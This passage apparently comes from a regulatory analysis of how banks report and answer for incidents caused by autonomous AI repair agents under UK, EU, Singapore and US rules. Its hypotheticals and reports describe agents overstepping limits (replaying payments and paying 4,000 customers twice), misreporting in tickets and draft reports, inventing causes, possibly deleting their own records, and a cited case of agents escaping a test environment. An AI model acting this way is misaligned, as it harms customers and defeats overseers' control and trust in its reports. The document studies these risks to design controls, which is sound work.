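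| Singapore | A critical system fails, or a security incident occurs, with a severe and widespread impact on operations or a material impact on customers | 1 hour after discovery | A report on cause and impact within 14 days | Reissued in 2024 |

The British thresholds depend on judgement. Some firms asked for fixed numbers, but the FCA refused because the rules cover firms of very different sizes. The Commission did set numbers, and the six thresholds under DORA are:

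- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value
- damage to reputation, such as media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients
- an incident longer than 24 hours, or a critical service down for more than two hours
- effects in two or more member states
- damage to data that harms the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements
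- costs above €100,000

A malicious break-in to a critical system that could lead to data loss is major even if it passes no other threshold.

The EU may change how banks send these reports through the "digital omnibus", a proposal to simplify EU digital law. It would route DORA reports through a single entry point shared with other reporting regimes, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to leave DORA out. It argued that firms would still have to prepare a different report for each law, and that an extra system between banks and supervisors could delay the response to a crisis. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating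 stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the omnibus has not yet changed DORA's deadlines.

### What starts the clock

Some of these deadlines, such as Singapore's one hour and the four hours for British payment providers, run from discovery or detection, which monitoring software can do by itself. Others, such as the American 36 hours and the general British 24 hours, run from a judgement that the incident is serious enough to report. DORA uses both, requiring a report within four hours of classification and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident.

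A bank that provides payment services is a payment service provider under UK law, so for payment outages the four-hour deadline overrides the 24-hour one. Suppose card payments fail for most of a bank's customers at 02:00, and an agent restores them at 03:30 without calling anyone. The four hours end at 06:00. If the FCA's reporting system is closed when the bank detects the incident, the bank can wait until it opens, but an engineer who finds the closed ticket at 10:00 is probably too late either way. Before the bank had an agent, someone would have been awake to send the report. The bank therefore has to wake somebody for an incident of this size, even if the repair needs no approval.

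A deadline that starts when a firm makes a judgement creates the opposite problem, because it may never start. The FCA's rule depends on what "the firm" reasonably believes, and neither the British nor the EU rules settle whether a conclusion reached by software counts as the firm's own. If it does, an agent that closes a ticket as minor has decided on the bank's behalf that no report is due. Otherwise, the bank has made no judgement until a person reads the ticket, perhaps at a weekly review.

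Neither reading would give much protection to a bank that missed a serious incident. The binding British rule requires a report as soon as practicable after the incident, and the 24 hours are how the regulators expect firms to interpret that. The FCA will not penalise a firm for reporting late if the incident only later became serious enough to report. This is much less likely to help a bank that had the information all along but had set up its process so that nobody would look at it.

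DORA's 24-hour outer limit has an exception. If a bank classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, it has four hours from the classification to report it. A bank that classifies slowly can therefore still technically meet the deadline, though its supervisor may ask why it took so long.

The simplest safeguard is to separate the repair from the decision to report. A program outside the agent can count failed and delayed payments and call a person well before the count reaches a reporting threshold. For a bank that handles two million payments a day, a 10% threshold is 200,000 payments, so the program might call someone at 50,000. That person decides whether the incident must be reported but doesn't have to approve the repair.

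### Repairs that regulators never see

If an agent detects that memory is filling up and restarts the payment servers one at a time before any payment slows down, the bank has nothing to report. The PRA calls this a near-miss, meaning an event that could have disrupted a service or lost external users' data but did not, and puts it outside the reporting rules. The FCA also counts incidents that did happen but that the firm contained before they met a threshold. If an agent ends an outage in six minutes, the FCA might therefore class it as a near-miss and the PRA as an incident too small to report, but the bank would normally report it to neither.

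Firms had asked for this exclusion, and it spares regulators from handling large numbers of trivial reports. It also means that regulators hear about an agent's worst failures and almost none of its successes. Suppose agents at British banks make 10,000 repairs in a year, 100 of them do harm, and five of those meet a reporting threshold. Regulators get five reports, and would get the same five if the agents had made 1,000 repairs or 100,000, so they cannot work out how reliable the agents are. They also miss the other 95 harmful repairs, which might have shown that one supplier's product keeps making the same mistake.

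If an incident met a reporting threshold before the agent ended it, the bank must still report it. Both British regulators let the bank mark the incident as resolved in its first report and go straight to the final one, but the first report is then longer. For an incident still under way, the bank has to fill in 11 fields, most of which it can answer from the alarm and the ticket. For a payment incident that is already over, it has to fill in about 25, including the downtime and the number and value of the payments affected. The bank has four hours to submit the first report in either case.

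Even when an incident falls below the thresholds, the FCA's Principle 11 and the PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 require a firm to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The FCA tells firms to consider whether a near-miss falls under this duty and, if so, to raise it with their usual supervisor instead of using the incident form. Supervisors do not expect to hear each time software restarts a crashed program. But if an agent was about to replay a whole day's payments and stopped only because an engineer happened to be watching, the bank should probably disclose it, because the controls meant to prevent the replay had failed.

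DORA also covers small faults that keep returning. The European Commission treats incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. Banks must check for such patterns every month. Suppose an agent keeps restarting the faulty payment release described earlier, and customers lose service for six minutes each time. After 21 restarts, in little more than a day, the downtime adds up to 126 minutes, over the two-hour threshold. But the monthly check depends on the recorded causes, so the bank will not connect the incidents if the agent has logged them as 21 unrelated slowdowns.

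Singapore's notice sets a stricter limit, allowing each critical system a total of four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. Forty outages of six minutes each would use up the allowance. A bank there has to count the outages that its agent ends quickly, even if it does not have to report each one.

Regulators could learn much more from an annual return that gave the number of repairs of each type made without human approval and how many had failed. None of the rules in the table requires such a return, but DORA obliges firms to record all their IT incidents, so an EU supervisor could ask to see those records. The FCA plans to review its rules two years after they start and could ask for these figures then.

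### When nobody is called

The PRA regards formal escalation to senior managers or the board as a likely sign that an incident has met a threshold. Its accompanying policy statement, also called *Operational resilience* (2026), clarifies that merely informing senior managers of a serious incident is good practice and does not count as high-level escalation. The FCA also mentions a senior manager's involvement and the start of crisis procedures as possible signs.

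Escalation is a sign of how serious an incident is because engineers tend to call more senior people as it gets worse. When an agent handles an incident alone, nobody escalates it, so a bank that uses escalation to identify reportable incidents will miss some of them.

The British form has the same weakness. The bank must rate the incident's severity according to who became involved. "Low" means that the functional teams dealt with it, "medium" that the firm invoked crisis management, and "high" that it activated its most senior command. An outage that stopped half a million payments for 20 minutes would be "low" by these definitions if an agent repaired it without help. A supervisor who sorted reports by severity might read the report on this outage last.

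A bank that fails to report an incident cannot excuse itself by saying that the incident was never escalated. The FCA warns firms not to leave out a relevant incident solely because it fell below their own severity level. To catch such incidents, a bank can base escalation on measured harm. Its software might alert the incident manager whenever more than 20,000 payments fail, or whenever an agent's repair has sent, repeated or cancelled payments, even if the repair seems to have worked.

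### Six minutes of outage and 4,000 duplicate payments

Suppose a bank lets its agent replay payment queues without human approval, which the policy in the previous section would forbid. At 08:00 on a Monday, the bank loses its connection to the payment network. The agent restores the connection six minutes later, replays the 36,000 payments that have no confirmation and closes the ticket. But 4,000 of them had already reached the network, so the bank pays them twice. Payment operations staff discover this at 17:06, when they compare the bank's list of payments with the network's. The average payment is 150 in the local currency, so the bank has sent 600,000 too much. The bank has a million payment customers and handles two million payments on a normal day.

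At 08:06 the bank knows only that 36,000 payments, or 1.8% of the day's total, were a few minutes late. That crosses none of the EU's thresholds and would hardly be a material disruption in the United States. In Britain, the bank might hesitate because of an FCA case study in which a payment firm reports an incident after a bad software change affected more than £5 million of card payments. The late payments here come to £5.4 million. But the FCA's case studies are only illustrations, and the customers in that one could not pay at all. The answer is least clear in Singapore, where the bank has until 09:00 to decide whether the failure materially affected its customers.

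The duplicates change the answers.

| | Must the bank report? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Almost certainly | 22:00, if the bank classifies the incident as major at 18:00 |
| UK | A matter of judgement, but reporting is safer | 21:06 if the time runs from the discovery of the duplicates, or 12:00 if it runs from the first alarm |
| Singapore | Probably | 18:06, or 09:00 if it runs from the first alarm |
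| US | Probably not | 06:00 on Wednesday, if the bank determines at 18:00 on Monday that it must |

The EU rules are the clearest because the Commission set numerical thresholds. Payments are a critical service, so the incident is major if it passes two of them. If recipients return nine-tenths of the €600,000 in duplicate payments, the bank loses €60,000. If each duplicate also takes 15 minutes of extra staff time at €50 an hour, that adds €50,000, and the total of €110,000 passes the threshold for losses. The Commission also tells firms to calculate losses before subtracting any money they recover, so the full €600,000 might count. The incident will probably pass the threshold for complaints too, since thousands of customers will see that they have paid twice. Once the incident is major, DORA also requires the bank to tell the affected clients, because the incident has harmed their financial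 interests.

The data threshold is less certain. The ledger may now contain 4,000 false debits, but the Commission counts inaccurate data only if the change was "non-authorised". The bank could argue that the changes were authorised because it had authorised its agent to make changes, and a supervisor could reply that nobody had authorised paying people twice. The bank does not need to settle this, because it has passed two other thresholds.

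In Britain, the bank has to decide whether the duplicates pose a risk of intolerable harm from which customers cannot easily recover. They may not if the bank can refund every payer that evening, but the case for reporting is much stronger if some customers have already missed a rent payment. The sum is too small to threaten the soundness of a bank this size, so the bank may not need to involve the PRA. If the bank is unsure, reporting is the better choice, because it can withdraw the report if it later concludes that the incident fell below the thresholds.

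The British deadline is less clear than the duty to report. In an example from the PRA, an analyst uploads a faulty payment file, a check misses the error, and the bank sends wrong instructions that it later has to unwind. The PRA treats these as linked events in one incident. By the same reasoning, the outage and the duplicates are one incident, which the bank's software detected at 08:00. The FCA's rule gives the bank four hours from first detecting a *major* incident, and at 08:00 nobody could have known that it would become one. The bank can therefore argue that the four hours began at 17:06. But the FCA's guidance says only "the incident", which would put the deadline at noon, five hours before anyone knew about the duplicates. The bank should report at once and explain the delay.

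The American rule is the most lenient in this case. It covers accidental faults as well as attacks, but 4,000 customers out of a million are unlikely to be a material share. Singapore's rule depends on whether the impact on customers was material, and the impact of 4,000 double payments probably was. A bank there has one hour to decide.

### A common format and the records behind it

A bank that operates in several of these places has to describe the same incident to each regulator. To make this easier, the Financial Stability Board published the final version of its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE provides common fields and categories for incident reports. The British regulators based their form's three phases and its categories for an incident's status, severity and origin on FIRE. Each regulator still sets its own thresholds and deadlines, so FIRE would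 not have changed any of the answers in the case above.

The origin categories do not suit agents well. A bank can choose "internal" (a resource it employs directly), "external", "third party", "unknown" or "other". Suppose the agent that duplicated the payments is a cloud provider's product, running on another company's model with permissions the bank granted. One bank might choose "internal" because its own settings allowed the replay. Another might choose "third party", and would then have to name the supplier. The FCA wants to use these reports to spot supplier failures that affect many firms at once. If ten banks with the same agent all choose "internal", the reports will look like ten unrelated mistakes.

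The form also has no field for whether a person approved the repair. A bank should state this, and name the agent's supplier, in the free-text description of what it did to recover. Otherwise, regulators cannot tell repairs made without human approval from other repairs, even among the incidents reported to them.

To complete the form accurately, a bank needs records that an agent's repair can easily destroy or distort.

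| What the report must state | Record to keep | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident began and when the bank detected it | Logs from servers and the network | A restart erases them |
| When service returned | A count of completed payments from outside the agent | The agent closes the ticket before the backlog has cleared |
| How many customers and payments it affected | Each payment's reference, and the network's own list | Duplicates look like successful payments |
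| What the bank did to recover | Every command, with its time, target and result | A summary leaves out failed attempts |
| The root cause | Measurements from before the repair, and the explanations the agent rejected | The repair removes the evidence |
| What triggered the report | The figures at the time, and the name of whoever decided | Nobody decided |

The ticket is a poor record of how long an incident lasted. Under the European Commission's rules, if a bank learns that an incident began before it was detected, the bank must measure its duration from the moment the logs first show the incident. Downtime also continues until the bank has fully provided any service that the outage delayed. In the earlier example, the backlog took 50 minutes to clear, so a ticket closed when the payment service recovered would understate the downtime by that much.

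The final British report must also state how much of its impact tolerance the bank used, and that figure depends on what the bank measures. If the tolerance for payments is four hours, a six-minute outage uses 2.5% of it. The FCA also allows other measures, such as a tolerance of 500 complaints. If a fifth of the 4,000 customers who paid twice complain, the same incident uses 160% of that tolerance, but a bank that records only the time would report 2.5%.

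The cause can be the hardest thing to reconstruct. An agent can make different decisions from the same evidence, so rerunning the agent will not show why it replayed the queue. The bank has to store the data the agent received, its instructions and permissions, and the model version it used. The bank must keep these records where the agent cannot access them, because an agent that can delete files to free up space could also delete the records of its own repair.

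### Letting the agent write the report

An agent can draft a report within seconds of a repair, since it already has the timeline. This speed is attractive when the deadline is one or four hours. People are often slow to report, and the FCA found that many firms were reporting incidents several days after first detecting them.

In the duplicate-payment case, however, an agent's draft at 08:07 would correctly state that the connection failed at 08:00 and returned at 08:06, and that the bank had sent every waiting payment. If the draft added that customers had suffered no lasting harm, that claim would be false but consistent with everything the agent had measured. An agent that misjudges its repair will repeat the mistake in its report, and a regulator who reads only the report cannot detect it.

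The bank is responsible for mistakes in its incident reports. The FCA's rules on inaccurate, false or misleading information apply to these reports, whoever or whatever drafts them. But the PRA does not expect the senior manager responsible for operations to approve each report, and leaves the bank to organise its own checks. A bank could therefore let an agent make the repair, judge how serious the fault was and inform the regulator before any employee has read the report. That would be a mistake, because each step relies on the agent's view of the previous step.

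Agents also sometimes invent causes, as they did in the *ORCA-bench* tests. For a first report, the British form makes the cause optional, and the European Commission asks for the origin only if it is available. A bank can instruct its agent to leave these fields blank until a person has checked the evidence.

It is safer to have a simple program copy the times and payment counts from the bank's records and let the agent draft only the description. Someone with access to the payment network's list then checks the effect on customers and decides whether the incident meets a threshold. In urgent cases, that person need not wait for the draft, since the FCA suggests phoning or emailing the firm's usual supervisor before submitting the form. The check matters most for the first report, because the British form carries answers forward from each phase to the next. If the first report understates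 the number of payments affected, the final one will repeat the error unless someone corrects it from the records.

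## Who answers for what the agent did

A regulator that receives a report of a harmful repair will want to know who answers for it. The inquiry can start with the engineer who approved the repair, unless an agent acted alone. In that case, no one at the bank chose the repair, and the agent's maker may not know about the incident.

People use "accountability" for three different things:

- the firm's legal responsibility, which means that the bank has to compensate customers and may have to pay a fine
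- a named person's duty to take care, for which that person can be punished
- the ability to explain what happened and why

The bank whose agent replayed a queue and paid 4,000 people twice must refund the second payment to each customer, because each customer authorised only one. It owes the refund even though no employee authorised the second payment. UK payment law generally gives the bank until the end of the next business day after it learns of the mistake.

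The named person's duty is harder to determine. When no one approved the repair, investigators look earlier, at who let the agent replay queues and who should have noticed that it could.

The lack of human approval most affects the bank's ability to explain what the agent did. An approver could tell investigators what they saw on the screen and why they agreed. Without one, the bank has only its records and whatever reasons the agent gives when asked, and a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. A bank might therefore refund everyone by the evening and never learn why the agent chose the replay.

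### A named person in Britain

Britain has the most developed rules on personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most senior functions, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. The chief operations function (SMF24) covers a bank's internal operations and technology. Several people can share it, but the bank has to show that someone is responsible for every area. A repair agent therefore falls within some senior manager's area, even if that manager doesn't know about it.

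The person who holds the function is not liable for everything that goes wrong. Under the statute, a regulator can punish a senior manager if the bank broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. The regulator must prove all three points and is supposed to judge the steps without hindsight. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

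Neither test depends on who approved the harmful action. If an agent restarts the wrong servers, the regulator will look mainly at what the manager did in the months before.

### The TSB migration

The closest precedent is a bank's IT migration that did not involve AI. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new platform built by SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's parent, Sabadell. The data transferred intact, but the app, website, phone lines and branch technology failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB at least eight months to resolve, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer.

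SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no contracts of its own for this work. Seventeen days before the move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, and in the letter SABIS passed on assurances from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical. The PRA found the assurances were partly statements of good intention. Abarca then assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include the letter. Services that TSB had moved early had already suffered faults and slow recoveries, but TSB had not formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

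The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

The PRA punished Abarca, who did not cause the technical faults himself, for relying on a supplier's assurance that he had not tested. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the findings concerned his own conduct and that it remained open whether a senior manager could be liable for staff misconduct. That question may matter less for agents, because conduct rules apply only to people. An agent cannot break them, so a case against the manager would have to rest on what the manager did.

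The TSB case is a limited precedent. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. He also held a different function, SMF18, though the same conduct rule binds holders of SMF24. More importantly, TSB had planned its project for more than two years, while an agent's repair may take seconds. But a bank has months to decide whether to give an agent write authority, and the TSB case is a good guide to how a regulator might judge that decision.

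### Reasonable steps for an agent that acts alone

Each of the PRA's main criticisms has a counterpart for a repair agent.

| What the PRA criticised at TSB | What a senior manager could do about an agent |
|---|---|
| Relying on a supplier's statement that it expected to be ready | Have the bank test the agent on its own incidents, and count the harmful proposals that approvers refused |
| Failing to reassess the supplier after early services went wrong | Suspend the agent's authority after failed repairs or a change of model, until it qualifies again |
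| Giving the board one paragraph without the evidence | Show the board which repairs the agent makes alone, the evidence for each and the worst plausible result |
| Having too little sight of the supplier's own suppliers | Find out which language model the product uses and who can change it |

It was also "essentially impossible" for TSB to return to its old platform after the move. The PRA recorded this as background rather than as a failing. Irreversibility should count for more when an agent makes the change, because a bank can choose to limit the agent to reversible repairs.

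The PRA expects care in proportion to the risk, so a manager need not study every restart. Suppose two banks suffer the same 40-minute outage after an agent restarts a payment server at a bad moment. At the first bank, the agent had made 300 supervised proposals of that type, none of them harmful, and software limited it to one server at a time. At the second, the manager had accepted the supplier's default settings because the product scored well in a public test. Customers suffered equally at both banks, but only the second manager's conduct resembles Abarca's.

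The standard managers are held to may also rise as banks describe their controls publicly. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase listed controls it is building for more advanced agents, including traceable actions, limited access, circuit breakers, human override and "clear human accountability". A manager whose bank has none of these would find it harder to argue that expecting them was unreasonable.

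In principle, the test can also count against a manager for being too cautious. If a bank repeatedly exceeds its impact tolerance because nobody is awake to restart a server, and the restart is well tested and easy to undo, a regulator could ask why the bank had not automated it. A fixed script would often be enough to answer that criticism, so the criticism gives a manager little reason to rush to deploy an agent.

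### The board's responsibility in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes a bank's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing IT risk. The board must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for doing so. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training, so they could not easily defend themselves by saying they had not understood the agent. EU countries must let their authorities penalise individual board members and others who are responsible under national law for a breach. But DORA creates no equivalent of SMF24, and a duty shared by a whole board may be harder to enforce against any one member.

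DORA also requires banks to ensure that changes to IT systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". Under its detailed rules, the people who approve changes must be independent of those who request and carry them out. An agent that picks a repair, approves it and makes it would seem to break that rule.

A bank could get around this in two ways. It could argue that a person approved the type of change in advance, as with the standard changes IT departments have long used. That argument is convincing for a rollback the team tested before the release, but much weaker for a command the agent composed during the incident. The bank could also rely on the detailed rules that let it make an emergency change first and approve it afterwards. Those rules would cover an agent's repair during a serious outage at night, but they would be a poor basis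 for 40 repairs a week, because that many repairs would not all be emergencies in the ordinary sense.

### Whether the AI Act reaches IT operations

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but they probably do not apply to most repair agents at banks. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

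Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the most important for banks is assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The entry closest to IT operations covers "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines that infrastructure by reference to another EU law, which puts cloud providers and data centres under digital infrastructure and banks in a separate category. The preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. Its examples include systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

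An agent that restarts payment software does not protect a building or anyone's health. A cloud provider's agent that managed cooling in a data centre would come closer to doing so. A bank could still become subject to oversight duties by giving a general-purpose agent a second task, such as deciding loan applications, but those duties would arise from the lending.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The delay matters little for the repair of payment systems, because DORA already applies and covers the agent whatever technology it uses.

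### An exclusion with two readings in the United States

American law has no counterpart to SMF24. The most relevant guidance concerns model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC issued the new text as OCC Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

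The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they wrote that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, which excludes fixed rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks they wanted to reduce the number of systems covered. In self-healing systems, restart scripts fall outside the guidance because they are fixed rules, and agents fall outside because the guidance excludes agentic AI. The guidance could still cover an AIOps model that scores unusual behaviour, although such models seldom repair anything.

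Two American Banker articles disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations still apply, and that the agencies left agents out only to avoid setting fixed rules for a technology that changes so quickly. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* treats the exclusion as a gap that leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

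The first reading is legally stronger because the guidance was never enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the agencies kept their power to act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that had paid 4,000 people twice could not use the footnote as a defense.

The second reading is partly right on practical matters. For an ordinary model, a bank can look up what the agencies consider sound practice, such as having independent experts challenge the model and comparing its output with real results. For an agent, the bank has to work out its own equivalents, though it can borrow some from the guidance. For example, the guidance recommends further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose, and moving an agent from diagnosis to repair gives it a new purpose.

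### What American examiners ask

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026. Meanwhile, examiners have questioned banks directly.

In June 2026 The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited three people familiar with the examinations, who said examiners wanted to know whether banks had "kill switches" for their AI systems, who had the authority to intervene, and how the bank would leave a supplier after a safety breach. The examiners were gathering information and had not begun to restrict particular uses. They asked banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, but the article did not mention IT repairs. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources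 Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

A bank needs to do more than name the person who can switch off a repair agent. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI* argues that a kill switch without a tested fallback plan is itself a weakness, and that decisions stall when a committee shares responsibility. For a repair agent, the fallback is a team of engineers, and that person may hesitate to switch the agent off if the engineers are out of practice.

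State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for AI and does not mean that the systems surpass people.

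The OCC framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners judge a system by the consequences of failure and by how much agency the bank has given it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. By that standard, a bank takes on most of the risk when it grants write authority.

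The framework also covers people who watch an agent without approving each action. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), they should have the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". An engineer at home who needs 25 minutes to respond cannot intervene in a restart that takes ten seconds, so a bank that described this engineer as its human oversight could be challenged.

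The OCC says a bank "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, but the framework creates no new expectations for banks. American examiners can therefore ask who is responsible for an agent, but they cannot cite the framework as a rule requiring banks to name someone.

On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of AI safety testing and government-led responses to AI incidents, with public findings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their demand with the banking agencies' decision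 to leave agents out of their guidance. But that guidance applies to banks, while the attorneys general want to regulate AI developers, which would not determine who at a bank answers for a repair. Public findings could still help a bank learn how an agent had failed elsewhere before giving it any authority.

### Singapore's guidelines

Unlike the American agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore included AI agents from the start in the AI risk guidelines it proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025. The guidelines, which also cover generative AI, make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. They call for institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it.

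The last of these is the most directly relevant to no-touch repair. The same agent would score higher if it acted alone than if an engineer approved its proposals, so a bank would need stronger controls after removing the approval step. The Authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but it can consider a bank's compliance with them when judging how risky the bank is. The annual limit on a critical system's downtime is binding.

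### What a bank can pass on to its supplier

A bank can pass on work and some of the cost to its supplier. Its contract can require the supplier to keep detailed records, help investigate, give notice before changing the model and pay compensation for certain failures. Under DORA, contracts must require suppliers to help with incidents connected to their service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for critical functions must also give the bank rights to inspect the supplier and time to move elsewhere.

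A bank keeps its duties to customers and regulators when it uses an outside supplier. DORA leaves it fully responsible for meeting its obligations. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote in the Abarca case that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that it was not enough for Abarca to rely on subcontractors having suitable contracts. Guidance that American regulators proposed in September 2026 would keep banks liable for what suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). An agent that resends payments is arguably performing such an activity. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

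Compensation may also cover little of the loss. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a bank pays £500,000 a year for an agent and a bad repair costs it £5 million, such a cap leaves the bank to bear at least £4.5 million. The supplier may also deny fault. After the Kiro outage, Amazon blamed the permissions that its own engineers had set, and a supplier could similarly blame a bank for letting its agent delete things.

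Insurance may not cover the shortfall. American Banker cited a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found that lawsuits related to generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the growth rate is a poor measure of the size of the risk, but a bank should still check what its policy covers before relying on it.

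Banks may also lack evidence about a product because its supplier refuses to reveal how it works or which data its developers used. The April guidance tells banks to test suppliers' models even when they cannot see the code. The guidance doesn't cover agents, but this advice suits them well because a bank can count an agent's harmful proposals without knowing how the agent produced them.

### The responsibility gap

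Some philosophers think machines like these can cause harm that nobody is responsible for. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. Neither the maker nor the user can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular case, so neither can fairly be blamed for the result.

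The argument fits a repair agent quite well, because the agent's choices can vary from run to run and nobody has considered every possible choice in advance.

The firm's legal responsibility does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the particular act. In the Knight Capital case, nobody at the firm chose the four million trades, but the SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls, and the firm paid $12 million.

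For individuals, the usual reply is that whoever gave the agent authority is responsible for that decision. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's restarts do harm and that it makes 400 a year. Anyone with these figures can foresee about two harmful restarts a year, though not which ones they will be. The manager who let the agent act alone accepted those two in exchange for faster repairs, and can be asked whether that was sensible. Similarly, the manager could not have known that the agent's replay would send payments twice that Monday, but duplicates are a well-known danger of replaying a queue.

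This reply works if someone made the decision with adequate information. If a manager did so and the agent still caused harm, the bank pays and no individual is to blame. The same can happen when a careful engineer makes a mistake, but it may become more common as agents take over decisions that people used to make.

The reply is weaker when nobody made a decision. A bank can give an agent full autonomy by granting write permission and overlooking a default setting. A supplier can swap the model the bank tested for another one overnight. The British regime handles this better than the American one, because the holder of SMF24 is responsible for the area and can be at fault for not knowing. Under DORA, the board is in much the same position, but as a group.

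Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This could easily happen to an on-call engineer who received an alert at 03:00 and could not have stopped a ten-second action, or to an approver who had two minutes and only the agent's own summary to read. A bank that adds such an approver mainly to have someone to hold responsible makes the repair slower and no safer, and draws attention away from the people who set the agent's limits.

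To avoid this, a bank can require a senior manager to sign each grant of write authority. The grant would list the type of repair, the systems it covers, the model version and the supporting evidence, and it would expire on a set date or when the supplier changed the model. Software could then block any repair without a current grant, so that an oversight would leave the agent unable to act.
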